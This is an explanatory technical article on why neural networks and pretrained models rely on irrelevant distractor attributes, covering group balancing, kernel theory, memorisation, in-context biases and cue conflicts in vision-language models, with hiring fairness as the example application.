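| Task | Group discarded | Accuracy on blond men with the group | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person male? | blond women | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Is the person blond? | men who are not blond | 49.8% | 68.2% |

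In the hair-colour task, discarding the group left no men in the training data. A network trained only on pictures of women was better at identifying blond men as blond than one also trained on men with other hair colours. Those men were all labelled "not blond", so male features became evidence against blondness. The 95% intervals around the paired accuracies do not overlap (the closest pair is 75.1 ± 3.1 and 60.2 ± 7.3).

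Both options in the comparison leave blond men out of the data. An employer or developer who can obtain some examples of the missing group can do better by balancing the groups. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, using CelebA with all four combinations of hair colour and sex present. A network trained on all the data had a worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination where it did worst) of 36%. Retraining only its last layer, on a subset with equally many pictures of each combination, raised worst-group accuracy to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

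Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the gain to the position of extreme cases. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases of each label. A large group usually contains more unusual cases than a small one, and these push the boundary towards the small group. Cutting the groups to equal size corrects this shift. According to their proofs, the effect depends on the data having tails, as a bell curve does. If every group fills a region with sharp limits, a larger sample does not extend much further than a smaller one, so discarding cases brings no benefit.

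Language models show a similar effect. Some wrongly reject true statements, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces these errors partly to training examples that reject false ones. Removing those examples reduced the errors, as did adding examples that accept true statements. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding data from a second source lowered accuracy on the original source and worsened measures of fairness.

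### Why a correct example can do harm

Dasgupta and colleagues suggested that kernel theory might explain why the correctly labelled examples added in partial exposure change the outcome. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) gave such an explanation in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* They assume that the similarity of two objects depends only on how many attributes they share. Let S be the similarity of two objects that share one of their two attributes, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). S is 0.5 if the learner represents colour and shape separately, and lower if it also represents each combination of colour and shape as its own feature.

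The margin is the score in favour of the right label, and it equals 1 for every training object. For the test object, Lippl and Stachenfeld derive these margins, taking the similarity of objects with nothing in common as zero for partial exposure:

zero shot: S/(1 − S)

partial exposure: 2S²/(1 − 2S²)

At S = 0.5 both margins are 1, so the extra example does no harm. At S = 0.4 the margin is 0.67 without the extra example and 0.47 with it, and at S = 0.2 the margins are 0.25 and 0.09. Part of the loss occurs after both kinds of training, because the learner puts some of the weight on "green diamond" instead of "green", and that weight doesn't help it classify a green circle. Partial exposure adds a further loss because shape alone gives the right label for two of the three training combinations, and the learner can memorise the exception. Training favours small weights, and relying partly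 on shape keeps them smaller than relying on colour alone.

The margins never become negative, so on this theory similarity alone weakens the right answer without reversing it. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained image networks on two related tasks. In one, the networks had to add the values of two pictured items, and their answers for new pairs were too small, as the theory predicts. In the other, a context signal determined which of two items mattered. When the training data left out the most combinations, accuracy on the omitted ones was below chance because the networks used the context signal as a shortcut. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their exact size.

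Another result puts the blame on the learner and not on the data. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, with waterbirds on land missing from training. They assume that the bird and the background each contribute a separate term to the probability of a picture. The missing group then follows from the other three by arithmetic:

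waterbird on land = waterbird on water − landbird on water + landbird on land

In the same way, a green circle is a green diamond minus a purple diamond plus a purple circle. A learner that keeps the attributes apart therefore needs the purple circle, which zero-shot training lacks, even though that example lowers the accuracy of an ordinary network. Mahajan and colleagues built such a learner by training a classifier to predict both attributes together and then correcting it for the groups missing from training. They report that it handles missing groups better than earlier methods.

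Enough variety in the training data also helps ordinary networks. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image networks that were perfect on familiar combinations lost 60–80% of their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Training on four times as much data of the same kind left most of this gap, but training on more combinations narrowed it. Partial exposure is harmful because it adds a new value of the distractor with only one label.

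### What an auditor would need

A company that wanted to run this test on its hiring software would first need labels for both attributes on every training case. Accounting skill is harder to label than a first name, and without both labels the company cannot sort the cases into the four combinations. It would then have to train the system from scratch many times on each of the three mixtures. A customer who buys access to a finished model usually cannot label the training cases or retrain the system.

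The scores also describe a family of models rather than a particular one, because they are averages over many networks of the same design, trained on data that the experimenters arranged. The system an employer uses learned from different data, and its errors depend on that data as well as on the design. Even a single network can show both tendencies. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), transformers followed a rule for what they had learned in training and relied on similarity for examples in the prompt.

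Dasgupta and colleagues did not audit any decisions about people. They wrote that their measures "have the potential to be useful as diagnostics", but did not test this. Four of the six face pairs have "male" as the label, and only one has it as the distractor, which is the arrangement that matters for discrimination. In their conference slides, they concluded that "Machine learning systems are feature-biased and exemplar-based". The evidence comes from networks that were small even by 2022 standards, and the researchers left open which properties of a learner produce the two biases. Later work has mostly adapted the design or supplied theory for it, so the scores should not be applied to current language models.

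Newer models may behave quite differently. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers from a hidden category and judges which others belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found signs of both similarity and rules in the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini. *CogGym* (2026) describes a trial with the numbers 15, 39 and 35 in which only two of eleven people thought that 41 was likely to belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted 41 in every run, reasoning that all the numbers are odd. *CogGym* selected this trial because models and people disagreed on it, so it does not show how often they disagree, but it suggests that a recent model can be more rule-bound than people. Dasgupta and colleagues took the human answers for their own test from earlier psychology research rather than measuring them.

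### Can behaviour reveal the mechanism?

A positive EvR shows that an irrelevant attribute affected a learner's answers, but not that the learner stores examples. The logistic regression with the product attribute had a positive EvR, yet it keeps only a few weights after training. Conversely, Nosofsky's model stores every example, and its EvR is zero if colour gets all the attention. Neither case contradicts Dasgupta and colleagues, who classify learners by their behaviour, but "exemplar-based" does not describe what is inside the network.

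A 2026 dispute about language models shows how easily that mistake can happen. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) asked whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learns general categories of verbs before it learns how individual verbs are used. "Give" and "sell" belong to a class that takes a recipient after "to", while "go" and "walk" belong to one that takes a place. At many points during training, they compared the words the model predicted after each verb. Differences between these two classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences between verbs of the same class. A simple program that only counted which words occur near each verb showed the opposite order. They concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstractions first.

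Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested this inference on artificial learners that cannot form abstractions. Each learner keeps a separate record for every verb, and nothing it learns about one verb affects another. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a word as

(count of the word + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary, here 1,000. The constant k determines how strongly a single observation moves the estimate. If k is 0.001, one occurrence of a word raises its estimated probability from 0.001 to 0.5. If k is 1, the same occurrence raises it only to 0.002.

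With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. With k at 1, differences between classes came first in 70% of runs and differences between individual verbs in 17%. The learner was a pure memoriser throughout, so the order depended on its sensitivity to single observations. In a version without random variation, classes came first in 85% of runs.

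This happens because Jian and Manning's method uses a relative criterion for class differences and an absolute one for individual differences. It detects a class difference as soon as verbs are consistently closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are. It detects individual differences only once the average distance within a class passes a fixed threshold. A cautious learner changes all its estimates slowly, so it meets the relative criterion long before the absolute one. Houghton and Kapatsinski used invented word frequencies and only two verb classes, and they do not claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser. But their simulations show that the order in which the two differences appear cannot establish whether a model is one.

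EvR does not have this particular flaw, since both of its terms are accuracies on the same test cases. But the simulations suggest that any behavioural test of mechanism needs to be run on learners whose workings are known, to see whether different mechanisms can produce the same score. The test on points in a plane was such a check, and logistic regression with the product attribute produced the same kind of score as the Gaussian processes. An L1 penalty removed the effect from the regression, while a Gaussian process needs a longer lengthscale, so a developer who knows only that EvR is high does not know which change to make.

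## Why trained neural networks also lean on distractors

A trained neural network keeps only its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a score, and not its training examples. Yet the networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained tested as similarity-based. This is partly because in gradient descent, the usual training method, each training example also changes the network's scores for similar cases.

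### From gradient descent to a similarity score

Suppose a network gives a case x the score f(x), and each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Training reduces the squared error, which is half the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The gradient g(x) is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast f(x) changes as that weight increases. One step of gradient descent works as follows:

1. Each example changes the weights by η(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) g(xᵢ), where η is the step size. An example that already has the right score changes nothing.
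2. A small change in the weights alters the score of any other case x by the dot product of that change with g(x).
3. The score of x therefore changes by η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = g(x) · g(xᵢ).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name. Two cases are similar under this kernel if the same weights affect both their scores. The sum has the same form as the score of a similarity-based classifier, with each example's remaining error in place of its label.

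In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) added up the effect of every training step on the score of an input x. If the steps are very small, the final score is the initial score plus Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K is now the similarity accumulated over training and aᵢ reflects how large the error on example i was during training. The kernel usually changes as the weights change, but Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the network becomes an ordinary kernel method.

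In a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results, K is the dot product of the two lists of attributes. For the coloured shapes, coded as +1 and −1 as before, this is the number of matching attributes minus the number of mismatches, so shape counts as much as colour.

### Which patterns a network learns first

A kernel also determines how quickly training fits different patterns of scores across the training examples. Training fits certain patterns, called eigenvectors, independently of one another. The error along each eigenvector shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is training time. An eigenvalue is large when many similar examples push the scores in the same direction.

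Error can shrink much faster along some patterns than others. For 512 pictures of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next was 0.00108, so the error shrinks about 42 times as fast along the first pattern as along the second. In the first pattern, every picture had almost the same score.

Partial exposure with the coloured shapes gives a small example. In a linear model without a constant term, the pattern with the larger eigenvalue, 1.5, contrasts green diamonds with purple circles, which together make up three quarters of the training set. The other pattern contrasts green circles with purple diamonds. Its eigenvalue is only 0.5 because the purple diamonds are the only training examples that bear on it. At t = 1, the green diamond's score is 0.78 and the green circle's is 0.39. Shape therefore has a weight of −0.19, although colour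 alone explains every label.

With longer training, both scores approach 1 and the weight on shape returns to zero. Fast learning therefore explains why a distractor matters early in training, but not why it still matters at the end.

### Why the influence can last

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a reason why networks' reliance on distractors lasts. They study linear networks trained on clustered data. The distractor agrees with the label in the large clusters and disagrees with it in the small ones. The cases in each cluster scatter around an average.

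If the averages are at right angles to one another and have length 1, the formulas are simple. Let π be a cluster's share of the data and σ² the variance within clusters, taken as equal for all of them. The eigenvalue for the cluster's direction is σ² + π, and the weight that direction has after training is

w = π/(σ² + π)

With two clusters that each hold 45% of the data and two that each hold 5%, the results are:

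| Cluster's share | Variance | Eigenvalue | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 | 1.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

Scatter matters because weighting a cluster's direction helps only the cases in that cluster, while random variation along that direction disturbs the score of every case. For a small cluster, the harm usually outweighs the benefit. When every case has its cluster's label and the variance is 1, the model is about 76% accurate on the large clusters and 54% on the small ones. When the variance is 0.01, it makes almost no errors on either.

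The table also shows that how fast a network learns an attribute is a poor measure of how much it will rely on that attribute later. In the tight clusters, the model learns the common direction almost eight times as fast as the rare one, but the final weights are similar. In the scattered clusters, it learns the two directions at similar speeds, but the final weights differ more than sixfold.

The weight formula describes the best linear solution for unlimited data, so collecting more data with the same mixture would not remove the imbalance. It also does not depend on a fixed kernel. But it assumes clusters at right angles, which have nothing in common, whereas a waterbird photographed on land looks much like one on water. The formula therefore shows how a small group loses influence but leaves out the help that group could get from a discriminant it shares with a larger one.

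Relying on the common clusters can improve average accuracy. For regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and predicting well on data from the same source as the training set. An employer who checks only average accuracy may therefore choose the model that relies more on the distractor.

### Tests on photographs

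Lim and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, after pretraining on a large set of photographs. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background. The network correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water, but only 47% of those on land. On CelebA, it identified 83% of blond women as blond, compared with 40% of blond men.

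They then compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" that counted a bird as a waterbird only if it was on water, or a person as blond only if she was a woman. The shortcut labels aligned slightly better with the large eigenvalues of the network's kernel, by an average of 0.015 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset and training method.

The shortcut labels also matched the network's test predictions slightly more often than the true labels did, about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% against 95.1% on CelebA. This is weak evidence for the theory, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels based on what the network predicted for most members of each group. The eigenvalue comparison is more informative, but the differences are small and the two sets of labels agree on about 99% of the training pictures.

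One experiment shows a limit of the eigenvalue measure. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the images and trained a network without pretraining. Its test predictions followed the background more closely than the bird, yet the background labels aligned less well with the large eigenvalues than the true labels did. The network had first learned to label every bird a landbird, the majority class, and labels closer to that answer scored higher on the measure.

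Experiments that change the distractor itself give better support. When Lim and colleagues enlarged a patch in the corner of digit pictures, labels based on the patch aligned more closely with the large eigenvalues. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that adding random noise, which carried no information about the label, made the networks rely more on colour. We would expect this result from the weight formula, since noise increases the scatter within each cluster.

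### Other explanations

Other researchers have proposed different causes, which imply different remedies:

| Explanation | Why the network relies on the distractor | What should reduce the reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size and scatter | The distractor marks large groups of varied cases | Balancing the groups |
| Simplicity | A simpler function can detect it | Making the discriminant as easy to detect |
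| Margin | Training keeps pushing the scores of the two labels apart | Penalising large scores |
| Memorised exceptions | A large network can fit the exceptions one by one | Limiting the network's capacity to memorise |
| Availability | It is prominent in the input | Making it less prominent |
| Many weak attributes | Training on few examples gives weak evidence too much weight | More data, or removing weak attributes |

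Neural networks can rely on a simple attribute even when no group is rare. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data in which several attributes each predict the label perfectly, but one requires a simpler boundary than the others. When the experimenters scrambled the simplest attribute across the test cases, the networks ranked the cases no better than chance. Scrambling all the complex attributes instead left the ranking perfect.

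Such complete neglect of the harder attribute may occur only with artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias had used partly artificial datasets, whose attributes are easy to identify. Chaudhuri and colleagues more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA by retraining only a network's last layer, so the earlier layers must already have encoded much of the information about hair colour.

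Simplicity and group size can also work together. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse networks with a fixed kernel and find that the distractor dominates early training if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

Here βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the distractor and the discriminant, and α is the share of training cases in which the distractor agrees with the label. To meet the condition, the distractor needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the discriminant if they agree in 95% of cases, but twice as strong if they agree in 75%. When the groups are fully balanced, α is 0.5 and no distractor can meet the condition.

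Availability, or how easily a network picks up an attribute, covers more than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues separated availability from how well an attribute predicts the label, and varied availability by changing how much of an image the attribute occupied. This account is compatible with the one based on eigenvalues, since Lim and colleagues measure availability by alignment with the large eigenvalues, and the patch experiment supports both.

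The margin account is easier to test. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two labels' scores grows, even after the classifier labels every training case correctly. According to Lim and colleagues, Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that the resulting large margins cause linear networks to rely on shortcuts. To discourage large scores, they add a penalty of (λ/2)f(x)² to the loss, where λ now stands for the penalty's strength.

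Lim and colleagues proved that as this penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one given by squared error. That boundary can still lean towards the distractor, so large margins cannot be the only cause. Their ResNet-18 results were also about the same with cross-entropy, squared error and the penalty. But in their two-dimensional simulations, the penalty did change the boundary of a network trained with cross-entropy.

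Adding parameters to a network can also increase its reliance on a spurious correlation when training gives extra weight to minority groups, according to a finding cited in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues attributed this to memorisation. A large network can use the distractor for the majority and memorise the individual details of each exception, so it can fit the exceptions without learning the discriminant. Dasgupta and colleagues found that network size had no effect on their scores, but this doesn't count against the explanation, because their training sets contained no such exceptions to memorise.

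### Many weak attributes

A model can also rely on irrelevant or weak evidence because it has too little data. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that predict a label more often than it occurs. It cites a set of pictures in which a person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man. A model trained on those pictures was five times as likely to predict a woman as a man.

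The effect also appeared in artificial data in which the two labels were equally common. Each label had one attribute that predicted it well, and 1,000 weak attributes all pointed slightly towards one of the labels. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent gave the weak attributes too much weight, and together they made it predict that label in about 74% of cases instead of 50%.

In such simulations, the effect shrank as the training set grew, which distinguishes this account from that of Lim and colleagues. If a distractor's influence falls when a developer adds data with the same mixture of groups, overweighted weak attributes are a plausible cause, but if its influence stays the same, the mixture is more likely to be the cause.

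Leino and colleagues also found that removing weak attributes can help. They trained a deep network to predict whether people in CelebA photographs had the label "attractive", and it predicted the label 7.7 percentage points more often than it occurred. Keeping only the most influential internal features in the last layer reduced this excess to 0.2 points, while accuracy rose slightly from 79.6% to 79.9%. An L1 penalty was less reliable in tests with logistic regression, where it reduced the excess on some datasets but raised it from 23.1 to 35.5 points on a colon cancer dataset. These figures measure only how often a label is over-predicted overall, so they don't show whether any group was treated more fairly.

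### How far the kernel comparison holds

Practical networks have finite width, and their kernels change a great deal during training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained image networks normally, then froze the kernel and continued training. A kernel frozen after three or four passes through the data gave at most a third of the error of the initial kernel. One frozen after 15% to 45% of training performed about as well as the fully trained network. The networks therefore learn much of their measure of similarity from the data.

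Domingos's formula allows for a changing kernel, but his coefficients aᵢ depend on the new case x, unlike those of a standard kernel method. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) showed that the step sizes used in practice also make earlier versions of the formula inaccurate. The paper derived an exact version for classifiers of finite size and computed it for small image networks.

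An exact formula does not mean that a network uses every attribute. A learned kernel could give no weight to shape, just as Nosofsky's model does when all its attention is on colour.

Learning the kernel can make a network's behaviour more rule-like. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares how networks judge whether two symbols are the same. Networks with an almost fixed kernel relied on statistical associations and needed a lot of data, while those that changed their internal representations more could learn the general concept. Transformers have also followed rules when using what they learned in training.

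But a network that learns its own features may still rely on the distractor. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with two trainable layers. The label depends on whether two attributes differ, so neither is informative alone, while a third attribute agrees with the label in most training cases. The network learns the third attribute first, which slows its learning of the other two. If exceptions to this agreement are rare enough, accuracy on them approaches zero as the number of attributes grows, even when there is enough data to learn the true pattern if the distractor were absent. When exceptions remain a constant share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true pattern while retaining the distractor.

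The training method also affects how much a network relies on distractors. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that on artificial data, networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on a simple distractor, while those trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made more use of the discriminant. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches of training examples reduced reliance on colour. Their theory predicts the same effect, but it assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the discriminant and the distractor.

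Pretraining can reverse which feature a network relies on more. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats when most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. A network without pretraining relied more on colour, but one pretrained on photographs that included dogs and cats relied more on the animals themselves.

A distractor can also dominate a network's internal representation even when the network answers correctly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two unrelated attributes, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new cases, but the easy attribute accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Anyone who compares cases using that layer will mostly compare them on the easy attribute.

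### Why remembering exceptions can help

These results may give developers a reason to prevent networks from relying on individual examples, but doing so can make the networks less accurate on rare subgroups. *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, a 2020 paper by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, explains this tradeoff using data made up of many subgroups, a few common and most rare. A training set may contain only one example of a rare subgroup, and the learner cannot tell whether that example is an error or the only sign of a pattern that will occur again. If it ignores all such examples, it misses the real patterns along with the errors.

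A learner can lose accuracy by ignoring subgroups it has seen only once. Suppose a rule is right for 90% of cases, and the other 10% are split equally among 100 rare subgroups for which the rule is wrong. In a training set of 1,000 cases, about 37 of these subgroups will appear exactly once and another 26 more than once. A learner that remembers every example and recognises new members of the same subgroup reaches about 96% accuracy. One that ignores subgroups seen only once reaches about 93%, and one that follows only the rule stays at 90%.

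In the experiment with coloured shapes, the colour rule is correct by design, so remembering shapes can only do harm. An employer can't be sure that a hiring rule is correct. A rule that treats a long employment gap as a bad sign may be right for most applicants but wrong for people who left work to care for a relative, and a few remembered examples could correct it.

Memorisation helps these applicants only if the network treats new members of the subgroup as similar to the memorised ones. In the situation that Sagawa and colleagues describe, the network does not, because it fits each exception using details that no other case shares. Memorising these examples therefore improves the results on the training data without helping anyone else in the subgroup.

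An L1 penalty pushes a network to use fewer attributes. This can remove a distractor, but it can also remove an attribute that matters for only 1% of applicants, because that attribute does little to improve the overall fit.

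## Pretrained models as similarity-based classifiers

Many developers no longer train a network for each classification task. Instead, they use a model already trained on a large collection of texts or images. They can have it compare a new case with labelled examples in the prompt, or they can compare the embedding of the case with the embeddings of written descriptions of the labels. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the influence of a distractor depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

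### Labelled examples in the prompt

Most language models are transformers, networks that interpret each word by drawing on other words in the prompt. They do this through a mechanism called attention, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as a similarity-weighted average. The network computes one list of numbers, q, for the current word and another, kᵢ, for each word it can draw on. Their similarity is

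K(q, kᵢ) = exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The network then averages information from the other words, giving more weight to those with higher similarity. If that information consisted of the labels of the examples, the average would be Σᵢ yᵢK(q, kᵢ) / Σᵢ K(q, kᵢ), which has the same form as Nosofsky's share of total similarity.

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that ideal statistical inference from the examples in a prompt approaches this kind of average as the number of examples grows. They also found that the attention in language models matched this average. But as with other learned kernels, we can't tell from the formula which attributes matter, because pretraining determines how the network computes q and kᵢ.

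A behavioural test is therefore still needed. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used partial exposure in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each attribute, so neither attribute was easier to learn. Some small transformers learned the three combinations during training, storing the information in their weights. They always labelled the held-back fourth combination according to the rule.

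Chan and colleagues trained other small transformers to match a new object with one of three kinds of labelled object, a task that both rules and similarity can solve. They then showed these transformers the three combinations only in the prompt. The transformers gave the fourth combination each of the two plausible labels equally often, as we would expect from a learner that counts shared attributes. The prompt also contained a third label, which they would have chosen just as often if they had been guessing at random.

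The models may not have been simply adding up similarities, either. Chan and colleagues usually repeated one combination so that the two labels were equally common. In Nosofsky's model, removing the repetition would make the correct label less likely, but the pattern was the same without it.

The training data could change the strategy. When Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts that required the rule, it also followed the rule on new prompts. Adding layers or attention heads did not have this effect.

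They then tested language models by describing objects with colour and shape words and giving them nonsense labels. A model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) tended to generalize by colour when both attributes predicted the label. To account for this tendency, they measured how much more often the model classified by an attribute when that attribute was the discriminant in partial exposure than when the cues conflicted. The difference was positive for both colour and shape, so they called the model partly rule-based. The difference was smaller with 7 billion parameters and almost absent with 1 billion.

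This measure may overstate rule-following. Chan and colleagues assumed that a learner using only similarity would behave the same way in both conditions. But Nosofsky's model, which uses no rule, predicts a rise from 0.50 to 0.57 when the labels are equally common. A small difference is therefore weak evidence of a rule, although similarity alone does not explain why the difference grew with model size.

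### What newer models do with examples

Later results show that large models can do more than interpolate between similar cases, but they do not establish when a model will ignore a distractor. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) provides one of the clearest demonstrations, for rules stored in weights. A transformer had to predict whether a cell would be on or off, which depended on the parity of its neighbourhood (whether an odd or even number of cells was on). Changing any one cell reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to one missing from the training data all have the wrong label. Nearest neighbours and kernel methods must therefore fail on the missing pattern, but the transformer learned it. The experiment shows that transformers can learn such a rule, but not that language models usually do.

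In large language models, the difference between information in weights and information in prompts can be the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found in small transformers. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* found that finetuned models could fail to reverse a simple relation or draw a simple logical conclusion, while models given the same information in the prompt sometimes generalized better. The finetuned models improved when the finetuning data included conclusions that a model had drawn from prompts. These tests involved relations and logic instead of distractors, so they do not directly contradict the earlier result.

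Newer models do use the link between examples and labels. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) gave three models examples of sentiment and question classification, then changed which label went with which class. All three followed the new assignment, but they followed it less when the prompt kept the same texts and labels and broke the pairing between them. Rule-based and similarity-based learners would both react this way.

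In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on cue conflict and two related tasks. The models generally favoured shape over colour, unlike the 70-billion-parameter model of 2022, and favoured it more when the examples were photographs. In written examples, they tended to follow whichever attribute the description mentioned first. Word order was acting as a distractor, because "an object that has color red and shape cube" describes the same object with the two attributes in either order.

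These tendencies varied in size and even direction between models and tasks. Allen and colleagues also used only ambiguous examples, so they measured feature-level bias but did not test whether the models follow a rule when the examples support one.

### Distractors that enter through the prompt

The examples in a prompt can introduce a spurious correlation. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) used long texts as examples of one label and short texts as examples of the other. They tested five language models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. The models became less accurate on texts whose length did not match that of the examples with the same label.

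The length effect generally began at about eight examples and grew as the number rose towards 32. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the labels' examples was enough to produce it. Among models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger ones were not consistently more or less susceptible. Adding examples usually helps a model learn a task, but here it also gave the model more evidence that length predicted the label. Schoch and Ji could also use this mechanism to counter a reliance on length learned in finetuning, by giving the model examples with the opposite pattern.

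Better pretraining may make transformers less susceptible to distractors when they classify from examples. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that conventional training for this task left transformers susceptible, but training on a varied collection of artificial classification tasks produced a learner that also worked on unfamiliar tasks.

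Similarly, a model that learns to make decisions about people can learn an unwanted pattern along with the task. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested whether pretrained language models could predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without examples, the models did no better than chance, and their results hardly differed by race. With examples, every model became more accurate but also showed racial bias. The amount of bias depended more on how the experimenters selected the examples than on which model they used.

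Without examples, the models could not do the task at all, so their small racial gap was not evidence of a fair classifier. The later gaps do not prove that the models used race directly, because other attributes in the census data may be proxies for it. Still, anyone testing such a system needs to include the prompt examples it will actually use.

### Conflicting cues in pictures

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, also prefer some cues over others. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured these preferences in 15 models with downloadable weights. They combined photographs of different objects into one picture, so that each cue indicated a different object, and asked the models which of 16 options best described the picture. Each cue indicated every object equally often, so a preference for an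 object could not be mistaken for a preference for a cue.

The seven conflicts included pictures side by side or one above the other, a foreground picture overlapping another, and a written word over a photograph. In another, the coarse shading (low spatial frequencies) came from one photograph and the fine detail (high frequencies) from a second. The most technical conflict combined the phase of one image, which largely determines where its edges are, with the amplitude of another, which determines how strong each frequency is. The experimenters also showed the pictures to people, collecting ten answers for each. The results for three of the models were:

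| Share of answers that followed this cue | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left rather than right | 51% | 72% | 47% | 53% |
| Top rather than bottom | 51% | 69% | 35% | 62% |
| Foreground rather than background | 60% | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Green rather than red or blue channel | 71% | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| Low rather than high frequencies | 80% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
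| Phase rather than amplitude | 97% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Object rather than written word | 68% | 93% | 57% | 88% |

All the models shared people's preferences for phase, the foreground and the green channel, although the last two were weaker than in people. None relied on low frequencies nearly as much as people did. Larger models followed the object instead of the written word much more often. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did so 29% of the time, and the largest did so 96.5% of the time. The other preferences did not consistently improve with size.

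Either object in these pictures is a correct answer, so the table shows which cues a model uses by default. Gavrikov and colleagues also tried instructing each model to use a particular cue. This worked almost perfectly for position and written words, but it raised reliance on the foreground to at most 76% and barely affected the colour channels.

Labelled examples almost never changed how the models chose. The smaller Gemma model chose the bottom object in about 95% of cases, whether the five examples showed the bottom or the top object as correct. When asked to explain the pattern in examples where the written word was correct, the models identified it in 74–100% of explanations, yet they chose the word in only 3–39% of tests. They almost never identified the pattern for foreground, colour or frequency.

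A model can learn a pattern from examples without learning the one the user intended, so these failures need not conflict with Schoch and Ji's results. An instruction also cannot easily direct a model to information that its image representation hardly contains. Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on each model's internal layers to recover the objects. The classifiers reached 96–99% accuracy for position and for objects and words, but at most 72% for the two frequency cues and 49% for colour.

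The models' probabilities also barely reflected the ambiguity of a picture. On a scale from 0 (all probability on one cue) to 1 (equal probability on each), Gemma-4-12B averaged 0.04 when an object conflicted with a word. A user who relied on its confidence to find ambiguous pictures would miss most of these conflicts.

### Distractors in ordinary photographs

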